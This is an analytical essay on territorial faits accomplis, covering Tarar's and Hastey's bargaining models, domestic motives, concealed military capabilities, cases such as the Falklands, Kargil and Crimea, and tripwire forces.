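Portugal had some reason to hope that India was bluffing, because Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had said for fourteen years that he wanted to settle the matter peacefully. If he did mean to use force this time, Portugal would lose Goa whether or not it agreed to cede it. The added harm from refusing was tragic for the soldiers who died and their families, but small for the state. Ceding Goa on demand, however, would have made it hard for Salazar to explain why Portugal should keep its other "provinces", including Angola, where a rebellion against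 Portuguese rule had broken out earlier that year. Refusing also preserved Portugal's legal claim, and it recognised Indian sovereignty only in 1974, after a revolution had overthrown the dictatorship.

Goa illustrates why a state might refuse a demand for territory, but it can't show that most defenders reason this way. Salazar was unusually stubborn about the empire, and a different leader with the same garrison might have sold Goa years earlier. India also took Goa by brute force, since it defeated the garrison, although Portugal lost only a small part of its empire and chose not to fight on. Surprise mattered little because anyone could see the troops gathering.

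### Tarar's model of the fait accompli

Altman makes his arguments in words, while Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) gave the subject its first full mathematical model. As Hastey describes it, a dissatisfied state and a satisfied state dispute something divisible, such as land, and the balance of power between them stays constant. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations, or it can seize part of the land at some loss to itself, after which its opponent must accept the seizure or fight. Seizures happen in the model through two mechanisms, one informational and one that depends on the advantage of striking first.

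The informational mechanism comes from Fearon's first reason for war. A defender that underestimates the challenger offers too little, and the challenger takes the land instead. The challenger can also misjudge the defender. In the earlier example, the land is worth 10 and the challenger would win a war six times in ten. The defender will accept losing up to 8 if war would cost it 2, but only up to 7 if war would cost it 1. A challenger that doesn't know which is true can safely take 7, or it can take 8 and risk a war worth only 4 to it. Taking 8 is the better choice if the challenger is more than 75 per cent sure that the defender won't fight. A rational challenger can therefore start a war it didn't want by taking a reasonable gamble and losing.

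A first-strike advantage can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. A challenger that strikes first then wins with probability 0.85 and expects 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. A defender that strikes first wins with probability 0.65 and expects 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. The two sides would need a total of 11 to hold back, but the land is worth only 10, so no division of it would satisfy both.

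Powell traces pre-emptive attacks to the same commitment problem that produces preventive attacks, those made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Jackson, writing in War on the Rocks, likewise attributes Tarar's faits accomplis to a commitment problem. A hill that commands a valley can create such a problem. Neither the challenger nor the defender can convincingly promise to stay off it during negotiations, because whoever holds it when the talks end will get better terms. If the challenger can get there first, it therefore has a good reason to take the hill before demanding anything.

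A model like this shows that seizing land can be rational under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. To find that out, someone would have to measure what each side knew and what it stood to gain by moving first.

### Why a rising state seizes land although it risks war

Tarar's model keeps the balance of power fixed, so it can't easily explain why a state that has put up with a border for thirty years would take land across it this year. Hastey explains the timing by shifts in power. He adds the option of a fait accompli to an earlier model by Powell, in which a declining state faces a rising one.

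Each turn of the game, the declining state either attacks or offers the rising state a share of the disputed land, which may be no more than the rising state already has. The rising state can then accept the offer, attack, or seize as large a share as it likes. Seizing land does the rising state some harm, but less than a war would. After a seizure, the declining state must accept the new border or fight. A war ends the game, and the winner takes everything. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases by the same amount each turn until the shift in power is over.

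If the declining state knows exactly what a seizure would cost the rising state, it offers just enough to make seizing pointless, so no seizures happen. Once the shift is complete, that offer is *p* + *d* − α, where *p* is the rising state's chance of winning a war, *d* is what war would cost the declining state, and α is what the seizure would cost the rising state. Smaller offers are enough earlier on, because the rising state knows it can get more by waiting. The shift can then happen peacefully, through a series of concessions. But the declining state can also decide that the concessions will add up to too much and attack at the very beginning, when its chances are best.

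The option to seize land makes that early attack more likely. Suppose the rising state's chance of victory will grow from 0.4 to 0.7. The land is again worth 10, war costs each side 2, and a seizure costs 0.5. In Powell's original version, without seizures, the declining state can avoid war after the shift by conceding 7 − 2 = 5, which leaves it with 5. With seizures, it has to concede 7 + 2 − 0.5 = 8.5 and keeps only 1.5. Fighting at the start would give it an expected 6 − 2 = 4, which is worse than 5 but better than 1.5, so the possibility of seizure gives it a reason to attack early. It might still wait if the shift were slow enough for it to enjoy the old border for many years.

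So having the option can leave the rising state worse off, because it may provoke an attack. The rising state would be safer if it could promise never to seize anything, but Fearon's commitment problem applies here too. Other states would not believe the promise, because the rising state would gain by breaking it as soon as it was strong enough.

In Hastey's model, seizures happen when the declining state doesn't know how much its rival would lose by seizing land. It starts by offering little, waits to see whether the rising state accepts that, and eventually offers too little. The rising state then takes the land, and the declining state learns that its rival loses less by seizing land than it had hoped. The declining state may respond with better offers, or it may go to war because it concludes that even a fairly cautious rival would end up taking more than it could bear. The rising state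 seizes land despite that risk because the land it can take is worth more to it than the offer.

Rising states can also mislead their rivals about how readily they would seize territory. A state that finds seizures hard may carry out a few early ones, even though it loses more than it gains from them, to look bolder than it is and win bigger concessions later. A state may instead hold back if it finds seizures easy, because revealing this would provoke a preventive attack. When power is shifting quickly, such a state may even start a war rather than seize a piece of land, since the seizure would give this away and the state would then suffer the losses of both the seizure and the war.

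Hastey makes a mistake in his algebra for these bluffs. At one point he sets the value of war to the declining state equal to the land it would concede, when he should have used the land it would keep, as he does earlier in the chapter. This makes his exact threshold unreliable, but his verbal argument about who would bluff, and why, doesn't depend on that threshold.

To test the model, Hastey compares China's behavior in two seas. In the South China Sea, China was involved in about three incidents a year in the early 2000s and about twenty a year by 2009, and it went on to build artificial islands there. In the East China Sea, over the same years, it sent ships near the Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu in Chinese), which Japan controls, but did not try to take them. Chinese power was growing in both places, but Hastey argues that China had more to lose from a seizure in the east, where it faced Japan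 and Japan's American ally, than in the south, where several smaller states also had claims against one another and struggled to unite.

This comparison is sensible but is a weak test. It covers one challenger and two disputes, and Hastey knew how both had turned out when he chose them. Nobody can directly observe how much a seizure harms the state that carries it out, especially its reputation, so a researcher may be tempted to infer that the harm was small because China went ahead. The United States also has defence treaties with both the Philippines and Japan, so the existence of a treaty can't explain why the two disputes turned out differently. The model can at least be tested against other cases, because it predicts that a dispute stays frozen until the balance of power, or something else in the calculation, changes.

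### Leaders, officers and crowds

These explanations all treat a state as a single rational decision-maker that wants land, but governments consist of people who may care more about keeping their jobs than about land.

A leader may fear the humiliation of giving in to a threat more than the loss of the territory. A government can present itself as the victim of a crime if soldiers seize a province overnight, but a president who signs the province away can be blamed personally for losing it. Edvard Beneš resigned as president of Czechoslovakia within a week of the Munich agreement, partly under German pressure. King Carol II of Romania abdicated in September 1940, a week after Romania had to cede northern Transylvania to Hungary.

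In the refusal calculation, this kind of fear makes ceding a larger loss. If signing would do the leader harm equivalent to another 5, the loss from ceding is 15 instead of 10, and the extra harm from a seizure has to exceed about 11.4, not 4.3, before the leader gives in. Challengers can fear humiliation as well, since they look foolish if the other side rejects a public demand. The evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal. Testing it would require knowing whether leaders who sign land away lose office more often than leaders who have it taken from them.

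More evidence exists for motives from inside the challenging state. New Books Network's summary of *Taking Territory*, Altman's 2026 book, lists image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers as frequent motives for grabbing land. Altman and Lee describe taking land to be seen taking it, and someone with that motive has little use for a successful threat.

The book also attributes many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that the challenger misjudged. Tarar's rational gambler would sometimes misjudge too, but people who seize land to look bold probably put less effort into working out what the defender will tolerate, so they are likely to be wrong more often.

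*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a study in Vanderbilt University's repository, formally models the domestic motive. In the model, a government that fears overthrow seizes land to improve its position at home, even though this might lead to war. If both the government and its opponents value the land, the government takes it to satisfy them. If only the opponents value it, the government takes a smaller piece, provided the burden isn't too great. If the land is worthless to the government and the opposition sympathises with the country that loses it, the opposition gives up on a coup, which spares that country a damaging war. A government that is likely to fall and is unsure how its rival will react makes worse choices and runs a higher risk of escalation.

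The study tests the idea statistically and finds that land grabs become more likely as domestic turbulence increases. It also examines the 1963 Sand War between Algeria and Morocco, the Falklands, and Turkey's conflicts with Kurdish groups in the 2010s. The Falklands case fits the idea well. On 30 March 1982, Argentine police broke up a large demonstration against the junta in Buenos Aires, and three days later crowds filled the city's main square to cheer the landing.

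Argentina's junta may have wanted a triumph in the Falklands because of its troubles at home, and it may have chosen a sudden landing because Britain would otherwise have had time to react. The case therefore also fits the argument about surprise, and a single case can't show whether surprise or domestic trouble mattered more.

The statistical result linking unrest to seizures has a similar gap, because a government facing unrest could also try to rally its people with a public ultimatum, as governments have often done. To find out whether unrest makes leaders prefer taking territory to demanding it, a researcher would have to compare how often governments facing unrest do each. Altman's list of seizures and Sechser's list of threats cover most of the same years, so much of the data for that comparison already exists.

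## Can a seizure succeed if the taker has not shown its strength?

A compellent threat works only if the target believes that the challenger could carry it out. A state that demanded a province while hiding its army would gain nothing from the army, because the target would respond to what it could see. The initial seizure of territory doesn't depend on what the target believes. Argentine marines could take the Falklands in April 1982 regardless of what Britain thought of Argentina's armed forces.

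Even a target that believes in the challenger's strength may refuse a demand. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered other land in exchange. Finland could hardly have doubted that the Red Army was far larger than its own, but it refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) uses this crisis to argue that targets fear a reputation for giving in. A challenger can compensate for the harm to the target's reputation by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate that harm and so offer too little.

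A challenger that simply takes the land avoids these problems, but keeping it still depends on the loser deciding not to fight. In Altman's wallet example, the victim can see the gun. If the thief hides it under his coat instead, he can still grab the wallet, perhaps more easily, since the victim isn't on guard. But the victim now thinks the thief is unarmed and may well run after him. The thief then has to pull out the gun in a hurry, or use it, when he had hoped to get away without a fight.

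### What a challenger can hide

A challenger can hide its capabilities, its preparations, or the fact that it was responsible. These affect the loser's decision in different ways.

A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses much of its value once the adversary knows of it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast this with a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. One of their examples is an alleged American programme to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea found out which weaknesses the programme exploited, it could fix them.

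A state can also hide its preparations when everyone knows roughly how strong it is. In the autumn of 1950, as United Nations forces under American command advanced through North Korea, the United States knew that China had a large army but not where much of it was. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* recounts how more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers crossed into Korea unnoticed. They hid by day, and any unit that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when an aircraft appeared. In late November, the American command in the region still put their number at about 70,000. The UN offensive that began on 24 November ran into this hidden army and collapsed.

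China achieved surprise, but the hidden troops couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know they were there. Slantchev quotes Schelling, who saw "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". If China mainly wanted to keep American troops away from its border, entering early and openly might have done so without a major war. But Slantchev points out that China had a good reason to hide its troops, because American aircraft could have attacked them before they reached the battlefield.

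Third, a state can hide its responsibility for the seizure. President Vladimir Putin denied for weeks that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian, then acknowledged in April 2014 that Russian troops had been there. The disguise probably fooled few governments, but it gave them something to argue about in the days when a response would have mattered most.

Ukraine and its Western supporters, however, knew about Russia's army and nuclear weapons, so they had good reason to expect that a fight over Crimea would go badly. Russia hid its preparations and made a weak attempt to hide its responsibility, but it did not hide the capabilities that would deter anyone from taking the peninsula back.

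Pakistan tried a similar seizure at Kargil in 1999, with less success. Its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain positions that Indian troops had left for the winter. India discovered them in May. Pakistan claimed that the men were Kashmiri militants, but India fought for the positions and recovered most of them before Pakistan agreed in July to withdraw. Altman notes that this was one of only two times nuclear powers have fought each other. India knew that Pakistan had nuclear weapons, because Pakistan had tested them the year before. But Pakistan could hardly threaten war to protect the men after denying that they were its soldiers.

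Denying responsibility can be useful even when nobody believes the denial. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals often know about each other's covert operations and keep quiet, because publicity would push their leaders to escalate. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were flying against them and didn't announce it. But a government that has lost territory has less reason to keep quiet. A challenger also can't govern a place for long, or claim it legally, without admitting that it holds it. The image-conscious challengers that Altman and Lee describe also want credit for what they take.

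### When do states reveal a secret capability?

Green and Long describe a dilemma for a state with a clandestine capability. If the state keeps the capability secret, it deters nobody. If it claims to have the capability without offering proof, its adversary may not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, it risks showing the adversary how to defeat it. They introduce the dilemma with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but hasn't yet told anyone about it when an American general orders an attack.

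Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal hidden capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can give states more reason to do so. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if the state could duplicate it and the adversary might struggle to counter it.

In International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast episode about the article, Long explains that by "duplicate" he and Green mean that the owner has other ways to do the same job, not that rivals can copy the capability. A state with several ways to find enemy submarines can lose one and still find them. The safest capability to reveal is therefore one that the owner could replace and that the adversary would need years to counter. A state should guard a capability most closely when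 it has no substitute for it and the adversary could quickly defeat it.

Green and Long give a Cold War example of each kind. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages to show that Soviet officials were lying about it. This exposed one way of listening, but the United States had others, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

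Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The United States was very good at this in the 1960s but kept it secret, because it had no comparable source of warning that the Soviet Union was preparing for war and thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness if they learned of it. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, revealed the secret. The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range, which let its submarines stay near home under the protection of other forces. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to find them. By the 1980s, American admirals were discussing that ability fairly openly in Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines even if it knew it had to.

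This fits the argument well, because the same country hid a capability when it was fragile and advertised it when it was sturdier. But it is a single case, and Long's judgement that the later openness helped the United States is hard to test, because the Soviet Union had many other reasons to give up the competition. The evidence is also skewed toward capabilities that a state revealed or a spy betrayed, since researchers seldom learn about those that stayed secret.

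Rivals may also copy a capability they learn about. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, discusses the danger that technology will spread. Copying can do more damage than a countermeasure because it gives the rival a new weapon, rather than only removing the owner's advantage.

### How large a piece can the challenger keep?

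A simple calculation shows what a hidden capability does to a fait accompli. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose a challenger has seized a piece of land and the defender is deciding whether to fight for it. The defender would lose *c* in the fighting, and it thinks it has a chance *q* of getting the land back. If the land is worth *V*, the defender fights when *q* × *V* is greater than *c*, so the largest piece it will let go is worth *c* / *q*.

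Let *c* be 4, and suppose the defender believes its chance is 0.6. It will let go of anything worth up to about 6.7. Now suppose the challenger has a secret capability that cuts the defender's real chance to 0.2. If the defender knew this, it would let go of anything worth up to 20. But it could also start to adapt, and we can suppose it eventually gets its chance back up to 0.5.

| What the defender knows | Chance it believes it has | Real chance | Largest piece it lets go |
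|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the capability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| About the capability, but has had no time to adapt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| About the capability, and has adapted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

In the first row, the challenger is strong enough to keep a piece worth 20 but can safely take only a third of that, because only the strength the defender knows about deters it. *Conceal or Reveal* describes such adversaries as "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

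If the challenger forgets that the defender doesn't know its strength, it can start a war that it wanted to avoid. Suppose it takes a piece worth 10, thinking that nobody in the defender's position would fight. The defender puts its chance of winning at 0.6, so it expects to gain 6 and lose 4 by fighting, and it fights. Its real chance is 0.2, which gives an expected gain of only 2, so it wouldn't have fought if it had known the truth. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, warns the United States of a similar danger. Rivals who discount its classified capabilities may be too confident of winning, and may even be emboldened to use force. A state with a secret lead in AI would run the same risk after a seizure, if it could keep the lead secret at all.

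A challenger that doesn't mind a war can ignore the limit, take more and let the defender attack. But it is then counting on beating the defender's army, which is much closer to brute force than to a fait accompli.

Revealing the capability gains the challenger little and could leave it worse off. Once the defender has adapted, the safe piece is worth 8 instead of 6.7, but the challenger's chance of winning a war has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, and it may have lost the surprise it needed to take the land. If the revelation alarms the defender into putting a strong garrison nearby, or lets it copy the capability, the defender's chance of recovering the land could rise to 0.7. The safe piece would then be worth only 5.7, less than the 6.7 it was worth when the capability was secret.

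Green and Long's two conditions also matter here. If the challenger has a second way to hold the defender's chance down to 0.2, it can reveal the first and lose little. If the defender needs ten years to adapt, the limit stays near 20 for much of that time.

A slow response by the defender may only postpone the challenger's problem, though. Long argues that revealing a capability in a crisis is of limited use unless the state can lock in the political gain. In his example, the adversary in a territorial dispute backs down, fixes the weaknesses the crisis exposed and returns two years later. Suppose the challenger reveals its capability and takes a piece of land worth 15. At first, the defender expects to recover only 3 by fighting and to lose 4 in doing so. Once it has adapted, it expects to recover 7.5, which makes fighting worthwhile. The challenger can then keep the land only if it has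 used the time in between to make a counter-attack harder or more damaging to the defender, for example by building fortifications.

The calculation also treats *c* as fixed, although many weapons work mainly by raising it. Nuclear weapons may do little to help a state hold a particular hill, but they make fighting for it far more dangerous. If a weapon doubled *c* to 8 while the defender's chance stayed at 0.6, the largest safe piece would also double, to about 13.3, but only if the defender knew about the weapon. A real government also considers its allies, its reputation and what the challenger might take next, all of which can make it fight for a piece that looks too small to be worth it.

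### Why a strong state might still want to look weak

The case for revealing strength assumes that the challenger wants to avoid war. But the challenger can't be sure that the defender will back down, and if war comes, it would rather face a defender who underestimated it.

Slantchev models this conflict of motives. A challenger demands a share of something, and the defender doesn't know whether the challenger is strong or weak. If the defender refuses, there is a war, and it must decide whether to mobilise extra forces or fight with what it has. In the model, mobilising extra forces is worthwhile only against a strong challenger.

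As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 10 and extra forces cost the defender 1.5. Those forces raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points against a weak challenger, which is worth 0.5, and by 30 points against a strong one, which is worth 3. The defender should then mobilise only if it thinks the challenger is more than 40 per cent likely to be strong. If a strong challenger stays below that level of suspicion, its chance of winning is 30 points higher than if the defender had mobilised.

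Slantchev finds that a strong challenger will sometimes pretend to be weak while bargaining. A weak challenger makes a modest demand. A strong one sometimes makes the same demand and sometimes a larger one, which reveals its strength. The defender is less likely to refuse the modest demand, and if it does refuse, it doesn't mobilise. By making the modest demand, the strong challenger gives up some of what it could have gained by bargaining, but it has an advantage if war follows. China may have done roughly this in 1950. Because strong challengers sometimes hide their strength, a defender can't safely conclude that a quiet opponent is weak.

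Slantchev models demands, but much of the argument should carry over to seizures. A defender that underestimates the challenger is more likely to fight for the lost land, and also likely to commit too little force. Concealment therefore makes war more likely but easier for the challenger to win. That trade-off suits a state that plans to use brute force, but usually not one that hopes to avoid war by presenting a fait accompli.

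### Taking first and showing strength afterwards

A state could get around this problem by hiding its preparations, taking the land, and only then revealing whatever will discourage the defender from fighting for it. The Soviet Union planned something like this in Cuba in 1962. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, meant to announce the nuclear missiles there in November, when they would be ready and the United States would have to accept them. But an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and the United States imposed a naval blockade before all the missiles were in place.

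Experts disagree about how useful it is to reveal a secret capability once a crisis has begun. Long thinks the benefit is usually small, because the gain is hard to lock in. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, are more optimistic. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, they use formal models and historical cases to identify three reasons a state might reveal a capability: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A challenger that has just seized land and wants to avoid a war could easily have the first or second reason. If it has already dug in by the time it reveals the capability, it may also have partly met Long's objection.

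The challenger doesn't have to reveal everything. Reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, US Naval War College professor Holmes (2020) recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. For instance, a navy might show that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away without revealing the technical details of its missiles and sensors. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but feeding it misleading information about how. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter stealth. The details of the deception come partly from one of its chief architects, who had an interest in describing it as a success.

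Even so, the defender has to believe what it sees. Holmes cites Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief, so deterrence is zero if the adversary's belief is zero. Belief can also be badly wrong in either direction. Late in the Cold War, Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the American ships stored far better weapons inside the hull. Mahnken suggests that the United States could bolster deterrence by hinting at capabilities that don't exist. A challenger could bluff in the same way to hold land it had seized, but it would be in serious trouble if the defender attacked anyway.

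The challenger may also be wrong about its own strength. Holmes points out that a weapon is likely to perform badly, and may not work at all, if its owner never practises with it under realistic conditions. Extreme secrecy makes such practice difficult. In the earlier calculation, the challenger was sure that its hidden capability would cut the defender's chance to 0.2. If it had never tried the capability outside a laboratory, it would have had to guess that number and would have learned the real one only if the defender fought.

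## When do defenders let a seizure stand, and can small ones add up?

A seizure lasts only if the loser lets it stand. Altman's 2017 manuscript lists 77 initial land grabs between 1918 and 2015, excluding cases where a state retook what it had just lost. Of the 77, 28 led to war and 28 led to a retaliatory land grab. When retaliatory grabs are included, the seizing state had lost the land again by the end of the dispute in about half of all cases.

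The published article has a few more cases than the manuscript. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory*, an account of the research for general readers in The National Interest, gives 84 initial seizures, 28 of which met immediate retaliation. Altman is right, as quoted there, that "most land grabs do not start wars", but more than a third of those in the manuscript did, a poor record for a method meant to avoid war.

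The two groups of 28 may overlap, because a war can follow a retaliatory grab, so between 21 and 49 of the 77 seizures met neither response. By one count, about a third of states that lose land this way make no immediate attempt to get it back. They tend to hold back when the land isn't vital to them and when waiting might bring a better settlement or let them deal with a more pressing threat.

Sometimes a defender lets a seizure stand because it has little choice. In November 1971, Iran occupied Greater and Lesser Tunb, two small islands in the Persian Gulf that belonged to the emirate of Ras al-Khaimah. Britain, whose treaties to protect the emirates were about to end, didn't want to fight Iran while leaving the Gulf. Ras al-Khaimah couldn't fight Iran alone, and Iran still holds the islands.

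States that do try to reverse a seizure usually succeed, probably in part because governments are more likely to try when they expect to win. A challenger that expected an easy gain may also give up once the gain proves hard to keep.

### Two seizures that led to war

In 1982, Argentina's military rulers didn't expect Britain to fight for the Falklands. Onishi (大西, 2023), in *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as responses to faits accomplis"), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says this was because the islands were thousands of miles from Britain, Britain seemed to have more important concerns, and Margaret Thatcher's government was cutting the navy to save money. The junta also thought the United States needed Argentina's help in Latin America and would stay neutral.

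Argentina's junta was so sure Britain wouldn't use force that it had made no plans to defend the Falklands after seizing them. After the landing, American officials told it repeatedly that Britain was preparing to fight and that the United States would take Britain's side, but the junta still didn't believe Britain would use force.

Argentina had tried to make the loss easier for Britain to accept by ordering its troops to avoid killing the British marines, none of whom died in the landing. But about 1,800 people lived on the islands, most of them determined to stay British, and Thatcher might not have survived politically if she had left them under Argentine rule. The first ships of the British task force sailed three days after the landing. The war killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders.

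Argentina's mistake in seizing the Falklands is easier to see in hindsight. Military analyst Kofman (2020) writes in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* that Argentina didn't expect the British navy to come, and that arguably the navy didn't expect to either.

India could hardly leave Pakistani guns on the ridges that Pakistan seized at Kargil in 1999. The ridges overlook the main road from Srinagar to Leh, which India used to supply its forces in Ladakh. The seizure had looked safer because nobody lived on the ridges and Indian troops had left them for the winter.

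The Pakistani generals who planned the operation seem to have expected India to be afraid to escalate against a nuclear-armed neighbour. They also seem to have hoped that other governments would be alarmed enough to demand a ceasefire, leaving Pakistan in control of the ridges. Other governments were alarmed, but they mostly pressed Pakistan to leave. India attacked the positions with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and lost more than 500 soldiers retaking them. It limited the danger of a larger war by ordering its forces not to cross the Line of Control.

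Military officers drove both decisions. Argentina had a military government, and a small group of generals planned Kargil, although Pakistanis still argue about how much their prime minister knew. This fits Altman and Lee's view that many seizures stem from career incentives within armed forces. An officer who hopes to advance his career by seizing territory may be a poor judge of whether the enemy will fight for it.

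### Which places are safest to take?

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* lists a low population and the absence of a garrison among the traits that make a seizure less likely to start a war. Small size also lowers the risk, because the defender has less to recover. A government that loses an uninhabited island hasn't abandoned any of its citizens. If the island has no garrison, the challenger can land without shooting anyone, so the defender has no dead soldiers to avenge and would have to fire the first shot to get the island back.

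The Falklands were a risky target because they had inhabitants and a tiny garrison. Kargil had neither in the winter when Pakistan moved in, and Pakistan took only a small area, but the result was still a war. Choosing a small, uninhabited and ungarrisoned target therefore improves a challenger's odds but doesn't make a seizure safe, because even an empty ridge can matter a great deal if it gives control of a road.

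The legal status of a place matters as well. In his dissertation, Altman finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, meaning either an island in an awkward position between two countries' main territories or a stretch of border that the two sides have never clearly defined. He finds that states are more likely to seize land in grey areas because they can more easily gain it there without provoking a war.

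The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret by itself because disputes often arise where a border is unclear. If two-thirds of all disputed places were grey areas, challengers would produce the same figure by choosing targets at random.

The 1949 ceasefire agreement between India and Pakistan described the line dividing Kashmir in detail only up to a certain point in the mountains, and said that it continued from there "north to the glaciers". The Line of Control, which replaced it in 1972, also left the stretch beyond that point unmarked. In April 1984, Indian troops occupied the heights above one of those glaciers, the Siachen. Pakistan tried to dislodge them and failed, but the fighting stayed local and India still holds the heights. Pakistan's operation at Kargil in 1999 crossed a part of the line that both countries had marked on maps, so other governments could easily tell who had broken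 the agreement. The unclear border was only one reason that India kept its gains when Pakistan did not. Siachen was also much harder to attack and had no important road below it.

Surveys in Taiwan give some reason to doubt that the public cares less about small, remote places. Taiwan governs several island groups close to the Chinese coast, including Kinmen and Matsu, which strategists often mention as possible targets for a limited Chinese seizure. Chubb, Fu and Lee (2026), in *Who would defend Kinmen and Matsu (and what is Wuchiu?)*, report on surveys of Taiwanese people from 2023 and 2024. Respondents approved of defending the offshore islands against a Chinese attack or blockade about as much as they approved of defending Taiwan itself. Supporters of the Democratic Progressive Party, which favours keeping Taiwan separate from China, were more willing than others to defend each of the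 islands.

If Taiwan's leaders felt bound by this opinion, China would run a high risk of war even by taking a small island. But people who approve of defence might not support a counter-attack to retake the island. After a fait accompli, Chinese troops would already be there, perhaps without having killed anyone, and Taiwan would have to start the fighting. A survey about an attack in progress can't show how many people would support that.

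### Why threats seldom undo a seizure

A state that has lost land and wants it back without a war has to compel the state that took it to return it. Among the 104 episodes from 1946 to 2001 in Sechser's dataset of threats, Onishi found ten in which a state demanded that another undo a fait accompli. One of the ten demands succeeded, compared with a third of all the threats in those years. All nine failures led to fighting, and in six the state that had made the threat later reversed the fait accompli by force.

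The success was the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Even there, the United States agreed in return not to invade Cuba and to withdraw its missiles from Turkey.

Ten cases are too few to be sure that these threats succeed less often than others. If each had a one-in-three chance of success, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of one success or none. Onishi also defines a fait accompli broadly. His list includes Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal and Syria's deployment of missiles in Lebanon.

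Four of his cases are limited seizures of disputed land. Saudi Arabia occupied the Buraimi oasis, on the frontier of Oman and Abu Dhabi, in 1952, and Britain retook it in 1955. Pakistan occupied part of the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on the Indian border, in 1965, and a tribunal later awarded it the area. Argentina took the Falklands in 1982 and lost them the same year. Eritrea seized the border town of Badme in 1998, and Ethiopia recaptured it in 1999. Threats failed to recover the land in all four cases, and in three the defender retook it by force. Altman, whom Onishi cites, also finds that threats have hardly ever recovered land lost this way.

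Onishi traces the failures to what the challenger believed before it acted. A state usually attempts a fait accompli because it expects the other side not to fight, or thinks it could cope if the other side did. A later threat therefore has to persuade leaders who have just risked a great deal on the belief that such a threat would be empty. They tend to keep that belief, as the Argentine junta did.

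In about half of the failures, the challenger thought its opponent wouldn't use force, and often expected an ally to hold the opponent back. Saudi Arabia, for example, was developing its oil with American help and asked the United States to restrain Britain over Buraimi, which it did for a time by persuading Britain to accept a standstill. In 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, thought the danger of a British attack over Suez would be greatest immediately after he nationalised the canal and would then fade. When Britain and France sent an ultimatum three months later, he took it for a bluff.

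In most of the failures, the challenger also thought it could win a war, or at least avoid losing one. Pakistan had good reason to think so in the Rann of Kutch, which its troops could reach more easily than India's. When fighting broke out in April 1965, India reinforced the area with one brigade and Pakistan with a division of four brigades. Egypt was badly wrong in 1967, when it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its commanders thought more than 80 per cent of their air force would survive an Israeli first strike, but Israel destroyed most of it on the first day of the war.

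Onishi adds that a challenger can be harder to compel after a fait accompli than before one. A leader who has just presented a seizure to cheering crowds can't easily give the land back.

These cases probably make threats look worse than they are. The dataset leaves out unspoken threats, and a less confident challenger might have withdrawn after a quiet warning, before anyone made a formal demand. Still, a government that has lost land would be unwise to rely on an ultimatum it isn't prepared to carry out.

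### Can a few soldiers prevent a seizure?

If getting land back is so difficult, the defender would do better to prevent the seizure. One cheap method is a tripwire force, which is too small to stop an attack but placed where the attacker would have to fight it. Schelling gave the classic argument for tripwires in *Arms and Influence*. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin couldn't have held the city, but he thought that if its soldiers died there, their governments would be unable to let the matter drop.

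Tripwire forces should work particularly well against a fait accompli, because the challenger hopes to take the land without starting a war. If it has to kill soldiers to do so, the defender is more likely to respond. Kofman recommends small garrisons, such as the Swedish force on Gotland in the Baltic and the Russian one on the Kuril Islands, which Japan claims. He doesn't think the defender needs to be stronger overall, and argues that reinforcements after the first troops bring rapidly diminishing returns. He also concedes that a state can't easily put tripwires on every uninhabited island and mountain pass.

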